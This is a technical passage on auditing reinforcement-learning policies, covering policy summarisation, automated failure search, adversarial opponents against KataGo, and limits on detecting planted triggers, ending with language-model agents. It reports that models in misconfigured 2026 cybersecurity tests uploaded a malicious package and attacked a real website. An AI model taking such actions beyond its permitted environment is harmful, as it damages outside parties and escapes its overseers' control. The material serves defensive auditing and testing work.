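If a tree performs as well as the network and the auditor can prove the important properties for it, the simplest option is to deploy the tree instead of the network. Fidelity to the network then no longer matters, because the proof applies to the policy in use. Bastani and colleagues built VIPER for this purpose. The approach has drawbacks on harder tasks. Their half-cheetah tree scores 4% less than the network and has far too many nodes for anyone to read.

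The tree first needs tests in which it acts on its own. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree meant to replace a pole-balancing network. On logged states, the tree's forces were close to the network's, but the tree can produce only a few fixed levels of force. When it controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between these levels, and the pole rocked between two angles. The pole never fell, but on a real machine this switching could wear out the motor.

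A proof about a surrogate also holds for the policy if the two are exactly equivalent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any random forest, a model that combines many trees, into a single tree with the same output for every input. For a large neural network, an equivalent tree would usually be far too big to read. Even approximate surrogates tend to become too big to read, so *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) divides the state space into regions and fits a simple policy in each. A fidelity report could also have one row per region.

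When no readable model performs nearly as well as the network, the network has to stay in use, and the surrogate mainly helps find states to check. A strange branch in the tree is a reason to query the network in the states that branch covers, but finding no strange branches is only weak evidence that the network has no faults. *ORCAID* (2026) automates part of this search for policies with continuous actions. It fits rules to the policy, mirrors a rule (from left to right, for example), and overrides the policy wherever the mirrored rule applies. If the return goes up, the policy was choosing badly in those states.

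## Choosing a few states for a person to review

When every readable imitation of a policy is too large or too inaccurate, a person can still watch the policy itself, but their time is limited. A self-driving car spends most of its hours on plain road or stuck in traffic, so a reviewer who watches random moments sees mostly that. Policy summarisation is the problem of choosing which clips to show. A selection rule picks $k$ clips, as many as the reviewer has time for, from recorded or simulated runs. Each clip contains $l$ consecutive states and the actions the policy took in them.

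### Ranking states by the cost of a mistake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, rank states by their importance, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest Q-value in the state:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same as the weight that VIPER gives a state when it fits a tree. Here is the calculation for three cells of the cliff grid, with $\gamma=1$:

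| Cell | Up | Right | Down | Left | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 8 | −7 | −5 | −5 | −7 | 2 |
| Start | −15 | −115 | −16 | −16 | 100 |
| Row 2, column 6 | −8 | −6 | −115 | −117 | 111 |

A wrong move in row 1, column 8 wastes at most two steps, while a step to the right from the start goes over the cliff. The cell with the bad arrow, in row 2, column 6, scores highest.

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the policy runs in a simulator:

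1. In each state, compute the importance.
2. Put the state on a list if the list has fewer than $k$ entries, or if the state is more important than the least important entry, which then drops off.
3. Save the states around it as a clip. Amir and Amir used clips of 40 states, ten of them after the important one.
4. Skip the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Stop after a set number of runs (they used 50) and show the reviewer the clips on the list.

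On the cliff grid, row 2, column 6 is never listed because no ordinary run visits it. Columns 1 to 6 of row 1 have the highest scores on the usual route, 109 each, because a step down from there puts the player on the arrows that lead to the fault. If someone corrected the bad arrow, those six cells would score 2. The clip shows only the player walking right, which reveals nothing about the fault, but a reviewer who also sees the Q-values might ask why stepping down onto a safe cell loses 109 points.

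The most important states in a game are often near copies of each other, and five clips of the same narrow escape waste places on the review list. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS, compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Less important states can then stay on the list because they compete only with similar ones. The person running it has to supply a measure of how similar two states are.

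### Whether the clips help people choose

Amir and Amir tested the method on Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. They trained one agent for 200 games, one for 400 and one for 2,000, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people recruited online saw summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

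People's odds of picking the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.38 times as high as with five random clips. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

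The first clips worked worst for the easiest pair of agents. The best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and several people expected it to die soon. A reviewer who watches a system from the start until time runs out is also selecting the first clips, probably without having decided to.

A second study with 48 people compared the two versions of HIGHLIGHTS. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart, the odds of choosing the better agent were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. People often explained their choice by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. The two versions didn't differ significantly on the other two pairs. Both beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

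People's confidence did not reliably reflect whether they were right. In the first study, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on the middle pair but felt no more confident. In the second, people were about equally confident with the basic version and random clips, despite the gap in accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out.

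### Other selection rules

The lowest Q-value in a state can belong to an action no sensible agent would consider, and this becomes more likely as the number of actions grows. Later versions of HIGHLIGHTS therefore subtract the second-highest Q-value from the highest, instead of the lowest. This changes the ranking a lot. The score for the start of the cliff grid falls from 100 to 1, because three of its four moves are harmless. The new measure gives high scores to states where only one action is good, and low scores to states where one careless action among several safe ones would be a disaster.

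Huang, Bhatia, Abbeel and Dragan proposed a similar idea, critical states, in 2018. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes these as states where a small change of action makes a large difference to the outcome. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) reports that showing people such states helped them decide when to trust an agent.

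One approach is to choose states that help a person predict what the policy does in the others. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) chose examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the whole policy. This requires a guess about how the learner generalises. It might copy the action from the most similar example, or infer a reward function from the examples and work out the best actions under it. In a simulation of HIV treatment, 12 examples chosen for the copying learner let it predict 89% of the policy's other actions, but the reward-inferring learner predicted only 44% from the same 12.

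They then asked 147 people to predict nine actions each. In the HIV task, 78% of people said they looked for similar cases. People who saw the examples chosen for a copying learner got 45% right, compared with 33% for those who saw the other set and 25% for guessing. In a grid world the two sets did equally well, at 38% and 37%. Accuracy there depended instead on how people reasoned. Those who described working out the agent's goal got 66% right, and those who described matching similar squares got 27%, though only 31 people described either method clearly.

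**States where two policies disagree.** Two good agents may act the same way in their most important states, so separate summaries of them can look identical. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) run one agent and check in every state which action the other would take. When the actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and then the simulator rewinds and the first agent continues. They rank the disagreements by the difference in value between the states the two agents reach, where a state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates. They then swap the agents' roles and repeat.

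In all three pairings of agents that played the road-crossing game Frogger, 74 people picked the better player significantly more often with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS did badly partly because of a single clip, in which the best agent hopped between logs and looked indecisive. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two simulated drivers gave more weight to things like speed or distance. The disagreement clips did clearly better in only one comparison, and that was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. With only five clips, chance differences in what they show can decide the result.

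This rule suits an auditor who is checking a retrained policy against the version it replaces. It misses faults that both versions share, because both act the same way there.

In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2021), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues ranked states by how much the policy's decisions there matter, adapting a method that programmers use to locate bugs. In each test run, they replaced the policy's action in a random subset of states with a default, such as repeating the previous action, and recorded whether the run still reached a chosen score. A state ranks high if runs tend to succeed when they use the policy's action there and fail when they use the default.

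To check the ranking, they let the policy act only in the highest-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In CartPole, the policy had to act in 31% of states to regain 90% of its performance, compared with 65% when they ranked the states at random. In six of 23 Atari games, the partial policy never got back to 90%. They ran no user study. A strong and a weak CartPole policy chose the same action in 80% of cases in the top tenth of states, and most of their differences were in lower-ranked states, so a person shown only the top of the list could miss them.

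Altmann and colleagues' method, REACT, looks for runs that differ from each other by changing where they begin. It keeps ten starting positions and alters and recombines them over 40 rounds. It favours positions whose runs take different routes, cover different amounts of the space, or differ in the policy's confidence in its actions.

Altmann and colleagues tried REACT on a policy that had learned to cross an empty grid from one starting cell. Their score, which they call fidelity, measures how much returns vary across the chosen runs and is unrelated to a surrogate's fidelity. Runs from the training start scored 0, runs from random starts scored 0.35, and runs chosen by REACT scored about 0.75. Random starts also sometimes missed the cells from which the agent stood still, which a reviewer would want to see. For a fully trained robot arm, REACT did no better than random starts. Altmann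 and colleagues judged REACT's clips only by computed scores, so nobody has shown that the clips help people.

### Adding highlights to the clips

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Huber and colleagues added such maps to clips of three Atari Pac-Man agents. One had the normal reward, one got points only for power pills, and one had a large penalty for being caught. Huber and colleagues split 133 people into four groups. Each person compared the agents in pairs and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy.

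| Clips | Better agent chosen | Score for picking the right objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips did little better than chance. The choice of states had a large effect, while the maps made no statistically significant difference to either measure. The maps may have slightly improved people's written descriptions of the strategy, which scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but that result was marginally significant.

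Most people never mentioned the maps when explaining their answers. One agent's highlighted areas were spread out because it hadn't yet learned what to look at, but some people in the pilot studies thought this made it a good agent, since it seemed to take in more information. Huber and colleagues' maps also looked much the same for different actions, which limits what they can show about a particular decision.

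### Summaries of teams

Video clips work badly for several robots acting at once, because the reviewer has to work out which robots are waiting for others. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) replace clips with a diagram showing which tasks must come before others and which robots do them. Their summary gives the three most common plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred.

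Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with a separate graph for each robot. Of their seven ratings of quality, only completeness differed significantly. In a second study with 21 people, written answers to questions such as when the robots do a certain task improved both accuracy and all seven ratings. So people can prefer the summary that helps them more, but an auditor can't rely on that. The participants were mostly students, and they answered questions about how the robots cooperate rather than looking for faults.

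These summaries include frequencies, which addresses a problem Amir and Amir reported with their own summaries. Their participants often based a choice on one striking event without knowing whether it happened in every game or in one game out of fifty.

### States the agent misjudges

HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's own Q-value estimates, whereas the cliff table above uses the true Q-values, worked out from the rules of the grid. If a trained agent moves down in row 2, column 6 because it rates that move highest, its estimates there must be wrong. Suppose they are −5 for down, −6 for right and −8 for up and left. The importance is then 3 instead of 111, and HIGHLIGHTS would not select the cell even if a run went through it.

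Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise the states people would consider important. Their participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best agent, and Amir and Amir think this could be because the weaker agents' estimates were less accurate. The CoinRun critic barely reacted to the coin, so importance computed from it would not mark the moment the agent ran past the coin.

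Amir and Amir suggested combining the importance scores of several agents, scoring whole runs instead of single states, and using regret or the spread of Q-values instead of the full range. Some later methods follow these suggestions or avoid the agent's estimates altogether:

| Selection rule | Depends on the agent's Q-values? | Can it show states outside normal runs? |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | No |
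| Disagreements | Yes, but on two agents' | Yes, when one agent leads the other somewhere new |
| Ranking by replaced decisions | No | Yes, because default actions lead off the usual route |
| REACT | No, only on its action probabilities | Yes, through new starting positions |

A second agent helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, and two agents trained in the same way on the same states may well share them.

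In *Know your Trajectory*, F, Jay and colleagues (2025) collected runs of a simulated moon lander throughout its training and ranked whole runs by the average importance of their states. The top five all hit the limit of 1,000 steps, with a mean reward of 117. When the researchers multiplied each state's importance by an estimate of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five averaged a reward of 207 in 319 steps. The closeness estimate also comes from the agent, so the ranking still depends on the agent's own estimates. Weighting by closeness also moves good runs to the top, which helps explain what a trained agent does well, but an auditor looking for faults would rather see the five runs that never landed.

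Their check of the result is more useful for an audit. In each state of a chosen run, they forbade the action the agent had taken and let the policy continue from whatever it did instead. In the run that the ordinary importance measure ranked highest, some of these alternatives did better than the original.

An auditor with a simulator can also measure the Q-values by forcing each available action in a state, following the policy to the end of the run and averaging the returns. With four actions and 100 runs each, this takes 400 runs per state, which is feasible for a few hundred states. The measured values also give the regret, which is the best Q-value minus that of the action the policy takes. Regret is 109 in row 2, column 6 and 0 in the other two cells of the table. It shows where the policy makes mistakes, whereas importance shows where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. Regret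 can't be measured from the agent's own estimates, because an agent that always takes its highest-rated action has an estimated regret of zero everywhere.

### What a reviewer can conclude

If a clip shows an unacceptable action, the policy takes that action in that state at least some of the time. Confirming this requires a replay to rule out a recording error, but no statistics.

If the clips show no failures, the reviewer can conclude only that the policy did nothing visibly wrong in the few states that a stated rule ranked highest, among those visited in a stated number of runs. The summaries in Huber and colleagues' study, for example, showed around 105 states from 10,000 recorded steps, or 1%. The reviewer can't estimate a failure rate from clips chosen for their importance, because they aren't a random sample. Even five clean clips drawn at random would only show, with 95% confidence,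 that fewer than about 45% of clips contain a failure. Readers need to know the rule, the source of the Q-values and the number of runs to interpret the reviewer's conclusion.

A summary is decent evidence about which of two policies plays better, but weak evidence about what a policy will do in other states. In Huber and colleagues' study, people shown well-chosen clips picked the better policy about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Lage and colleagues' HIV task, even the best-informed group got more than half of its predictions wrong. A reviewer who feels able to predict the policy after watching a summary should therefore write down some predictions and query the policy to check them.

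None of these studies asked people to find a specific fault. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which summaries helped people identify the situations where an agent needed more training, which is closer to an auditor's job. An audit team can test for this on its own system by changing the policy's action in one state that matters, building a summary of the altered policy in the usual way, and giving it to a reviewer who doesn't know about the change. If the altered state never appears among the clips, the selection rule would probably have missed a real fault there too. If it appears and the reviewer doesn't notice the change, the reviewer may need more context, or the team may need to query the policy directly in that kind of state.

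## Searching for the states where a policy fails

Every clip in a summary comes from an existing run, so a fault that appears in one run in 100,000 will almost never reach the reviewer. In failure search, a program looks for such faults directly. It tries a situation, checks how the policy does, and uses the result to choose the next one. The search needs a simulator and an audit criterion that a computer can check, such as "the robot fell".

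Random testing has no such feedback. It draws situations in proportion to how often they occur, so nearly all of its tests are of states that the policy handles well. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car maker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth selling. The rule of three gives a figure of about 300 million.

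### Starting from near-failures

Bak and Tran could trace aircraft collisions backwards because they had exact equations of motion. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) needed only a simulator, which they used to search forwards, noting where the search had to turn back. They tested agents that play Super Mario Bros., where the player runs through a level and dies by falling into a gap or touching an enemy.

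1. From the current state, try an action and continue from the state it leads to.
2. If the player dies, go back one state and try another action. If every action there fails, go back further.
3. Stop at the end of the level. The actions that survived form the reference run.
4. Mark each state on the reference run where another branch led only to death. These are the boundary states.

If the game is partly random, the search repeats each action. Seeing an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$ takes $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ tries, or 22 for a 10% outcome and 90% confidence.

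A test replays the reference run up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play for 40 steps. If the agent dies during those steps, it is fair to count this as a failure because the reference run survived from the same state. Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times and added tests that start slightly before or after the boundary.

The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a cluster. The agent with the largest set of actions died in about 38% of the tests at boundary states, and the agent with only two actions died in 10%. Tests from the added starting points also found deaths that the boundary tests had missed.

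Every test starts in a dangerous place, so these percentages are not accident rates for normal play. The search stops at its first success, so a clean result would cover only one route through the level.

### Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Fuzzing is a method from software testing that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. Tappler and colleagues applied it to sequences of button presses, starting from the reference run. Each generation has 50 sequences. The algorithm makes most of them by inserting, deleting, changing or appending stretches of actions in an earlier sequence, and the rest by joining parts of two. It then scores each sequence:

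$$F = 2\,(\text{new states reached}) + 1.5\,(\text{reward gained}) + 1\,(\text{penalties avoided})$$

Each term is scaled to a maximum of 1. High-scoring sequences are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Fifty generations, or 2,500 sequences, took a few hours on the laptop.

The best sequence of each generation then served as a test. The tester plays the first part of the sequence, hands over to the agent, and compares the agent's total reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. If a fixed list of button presses does better than the agent from the same state, the agent is choosing badly there, and the tester can tell without knowing the best possible score. None of the agents trained for 20,000 games came close to matching the sequences' reward.

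This score favours variety, so the search finds failures only as a by-product. Quality-diversity search aims for both variety and failures by keeping the best example found so far of each kind of situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses this method to find situations where a game-playing agent does badly, without training an opponent.

A fuzzer that finds no failures has searched only the states its mutations can reach. Suppose triggering a fault takes 12 exact button presses in a row, with five buttons available. There are about 244 million possible sequences, and the fuzzer will almost certainly miss the right one unless partial progress also raises the score.

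### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Searching for failures works best when each run helps show where to look next, but a pass-or-fail result gives almost no help when nearly every run passes. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that fell once in about 110,000 runs. They solved the problem by using records from its training, when it had fallen much more often.

They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To find failures, they drew many ordinary starting conditions, predicted the probability of failure for each, and ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest probability. They repeated this until the agent failed. The predictions took almost no computation compared with running the simulator.

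| Task | Runs to find a failure, random testing | Runs, with the predictor | Time, random testing | Time, with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

These figures are medians over five agents. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure on the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions.

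The predictor can also help to estimate the failure rate. The tester draws starting conditions from a skewed distribution $Q$ in place of the ordinary one, $P$, and corrects for the skew with weights:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t,\qquad Q(x)\propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure. If $f$ is right, sampling in proportion to its square root gives the estimate with the lowest variance. A kind of starting state that fails 100 times as often as another is then sampled 10 times as often, relative to its usual frequency. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 without it to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

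They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing that used more runs than training had, 36 never failed, so the tester would have had to choose among them at random. Choosing with the predictor instead gave a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. If the finished agent has a new kind of fault, the predictor directs the search away from it, and the estimated failure rate usually comes out too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The starting conditions all come from the ordinary distribution, so a search that finds no failures doesn't cover starting conditions outside that distribution.

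### Adaptive stress testing

A failure can also come from what happens during a run, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for ACAS X, searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A second program chooses the disturbance at every step and tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \log \Pr(\text{disturbance}_t)$$

with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the best score belongs to the likeliest failure. In large simulators, the second program is itself a reinforcement learner or a tree search.

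The cliff grid is small enough to search by hand. If the player slips to each side of the intended direction 10% of the time, the most likely failure is a single slip to the right at the start, which has probability 0.1. The next most likely begins with a slip to the right in row 2, column 0, after which the player follows the arrows along row 2 and over the edge at column 6. This takes one slip and seven normal moves, with probability $0.1\times0.8^7$, or about 0.02, and it leads the auditor to the bad arrow.

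The search result depends on the assumed probabilities of the disturbances. If the model leaves out a kind of disturbance, the search can't find failures that occur only with it. On a large system, the search may also find no failure because it settled on a poor strategy for choosing disturbances.

### Training an opponent

In a two-player game, the other player is part of the policy's environment, so a tester can freeze the policy and train an opponent to beat it. In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the most that any opponent could gain against it, compared with what that opponent would get against perfect play. A trained opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability.

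Agents that are closely matched in direct play can still differ widely in exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that such agents for a card game were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The comparison used one training run per agent, so luck may explain part of the gap.

In cooperative tasks, a hostile partner can always ruin the result by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a search that allows only rational partners. One policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the partner the search found. The policy relied on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise.

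### A superhuman Go program that amateurs' tricks can beat

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run its network on any position but could not read its weights. When choosing a move, the opponent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started winning.

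An opponent trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without lookahead, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the training with the rule in place, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo. The resulting opponent lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring.

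This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

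The opponent loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Amateurs and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old opponent then stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others by training a new opponent against each repaired program.

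| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with cyclic positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more than twice as much of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

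All five opponents used variants of the cyclic attack. Human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained against one is still vulnerable to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which the December 2023 version of KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An opponent exploiting it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

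Defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make a Go program safe.

The same experiment shows how misleading a failed search can be. In rounds five, six and eight, the new opponent did badly against its target program, which made those programs look more robust. The opponent from round nine then beat the programs from all the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck in training and that those programs were no more robust than the last one.

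According to KataGo's training site, the first official release to support transformer networks came out on 29 July 2026, and the project began using them to generate training games in late August. The announcements include no test against the cyclic attack. The new networks have the highest ratings so far, but those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure average strength against similar players. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to the attack, so there is good reason to test the new networks before assuming that the change of architecture has fixed the problem.

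Anyone who reports a search that found no failures should state which situations the search could reach, the method for choosing among them and the amount of computing used. Running the same search on a version known to have a fault also helps show whether the search can find one. If a search for weaknesses in a new Go program can't find the cyclic attack against the 2022 KataGo, finding nothing in the new program is very little evidence that it has no weaknesses.

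### How many queries a search can need

All these searches depend on some kind of hint, such as a near miss or an opponent that wins a little more often. Without hints, the auditor has to check possibilities one by one. The planted-trigger result by Shihab and colleagues is a special case of a more general bound. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely candidate policies, all with the same return. Each state has a usual answer, and at most $b$ candidates answer differently there. After $n$ queries, an auditor picks the right candidate with probability at most

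$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{nb+1}{M}\right\}$$

To see why, note that $n$ queries can expose at most $nb$ candidates. The policy is one of those with probability at most $nb/M$. Otherwise every answer was the usual one, and the auditor has to guess among the remaining $M-nb$ candidates. That guess adds

$$\frac{M-nb}{M}\times\frac{1}{M-nb}=\frac1M$$

With a million candidates, if each state can expose only one of them ($b=1$), a 90% chance of success takes at least 899,999 queries. If each state can expose 100, the minimum falls to 9,000.

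The hidden-branch MDP, the branching environment Shihab and colleagues use for the planted-trigger result, is the case $b=1$. Each run enters one of its $M$ branches at random. A branch is a long corridor, and each candidate acts the same way throughout it, so a second query in the same corridor gives no new information.

Watching runs is even slower than querying, because random runs enter some corridors repeatedly. With a million corridors, it takes about 2.3 million runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the one where the policy fails.

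In the noisy version, the auditor sees one sampled action per query, and a trigger only changes the probabilities. The task is to tell whether any of $M$ possible triggers is active. The number of samples needed is at least of the order of

$$\frac{M}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the action probabilities without and with the trigger. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much one sample reveals on average about which of the two is in force. If the auditor spreads $n$ samples over $M$ possible triggers, each gets $n/M$ of them and yields about $n\beta/M$ of evidence, which has to reach some fixed amount.

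Suppose there are 1,024 possible triggers, and the active one raises the probability of an action from 50% to 58%. Finding it takes on the order of 160,000 samples. If the trigger raises the probability only to 52%, the figure is 2.56 million, because an effect a quarter as large needs 16 times as many samples. A practical test needs more, since checking many triggers also produces false alarms.

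### When one query reveals a lot

The bound is weak when each query exposes many candidates. Shihab and colleagues show this with an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. There are 3,432 shortest routes, all with the same return. An auditor can identify the agent's route in 14 queries by querying the starting cell, following the answer to the next cell, and repeating.

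At the start, half of the routes go right and half go down, so $b$ is at least 1,716 and the formula does not rule out certain success after two queries. Counting answers gives a more useful bound. Each answer has two possible values, so telling 3,432 routes apart takes at least 12 queries, and the simple method uses only two more.

Real policies may lie anywhere between the corridors and the grid. KataGo's cyclic weakness is much easier to find than a planted trigger because it covers a family of positions. A partly successful attack also wins some games, and those wins can guide the search.

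### What extra access buys

A short list of candidates makes an audit easier, for instance if the auditor knows that the deployed policy is one of 50 saved versions from a training run. Shihab and colleagues show that it is then enough to query a set of states that includes, for every two candidates, at least one state where they act differently. Even if each version differs from the others in only one state of its own, 49 queries identify the deployed version, because a policy that acts as usual in 49 of those states must be the remaining version. The guarantee fails if the deployed policy isn't on the list, for example because somebody altered it after training.

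A trusted reference policy can reduce the number of candidates during training. Shihab and colleagues subtract a penalty from the return for every departure from the reference's occupancy:

$$\tilde V(\pi)=V(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi},d^{0})$$

$V(\pi)$ is the expected return, $d^0$ is the reference's occupancy, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical occupancies and 1 for occupancies that don't overlap. If the reference has the best possible return, any policy whose penalised score is within $\alpha$ of the reference's has an occupancy within $\alpha/\lambda$ of the reference's in total variation. On a 6-by-6 grid with $\alpha=0.01$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.02$ leaves 16 of the 252 shortest routes, and $\lambda=0.1$ leaves only the reference's route.

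The penalty is only as good as the reference, and occupancy is hard to measure in large environments. The penalty also does not constrain off-path states, so in the cliff grid it would never correct the arrow in row 2, column 6.

The bounds apply to auditors who can only send queries. An auditor with the weights can also use the proof methods for small networks, or compute which small change to an input would shift the output most. The weights can also help explain a fault after a search has found it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, only one of which contains a ring. The activity was similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests that they are linked to the weakness. An auditor could look for other positions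 that affect those channels in the same way and test KataGo on those positions first.

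## Auditing language-model agents

A language model is a policy too. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an agent, the program also passes some of the output to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and adds the results to the text.

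The state is therefore the whole context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and every tool result. The action is the next message or tool call. If an action $a$ consists of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, its probability in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(a_i\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Unless the program always picks the most likely token, two runs from the same context can end in different actions, so a single run gives only one sample of what the agent might do.

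### Why nobody can list the contexts

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has $(10^5)^{1000}=10^{5000}$ possible states. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, $10^{1000}$ would remain, and an agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A grid doesn't help either, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the right action, while rewording a whole page may change nothing. Proofs cover too few states, since the certificates for GPT-2 covered only tiny neighbourhoods of single inputs.

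The context can also describe the agent's environment incorrectly. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. This is a blind spot like those Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied, because the same command is acceptable in the simulation and harmful outside it, yet the context is almost the same in both.

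### One try and many tries

A model's answer to a single query is weak evidence of how it behaves, even in that one context. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four tries they solved every family at least once. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%.

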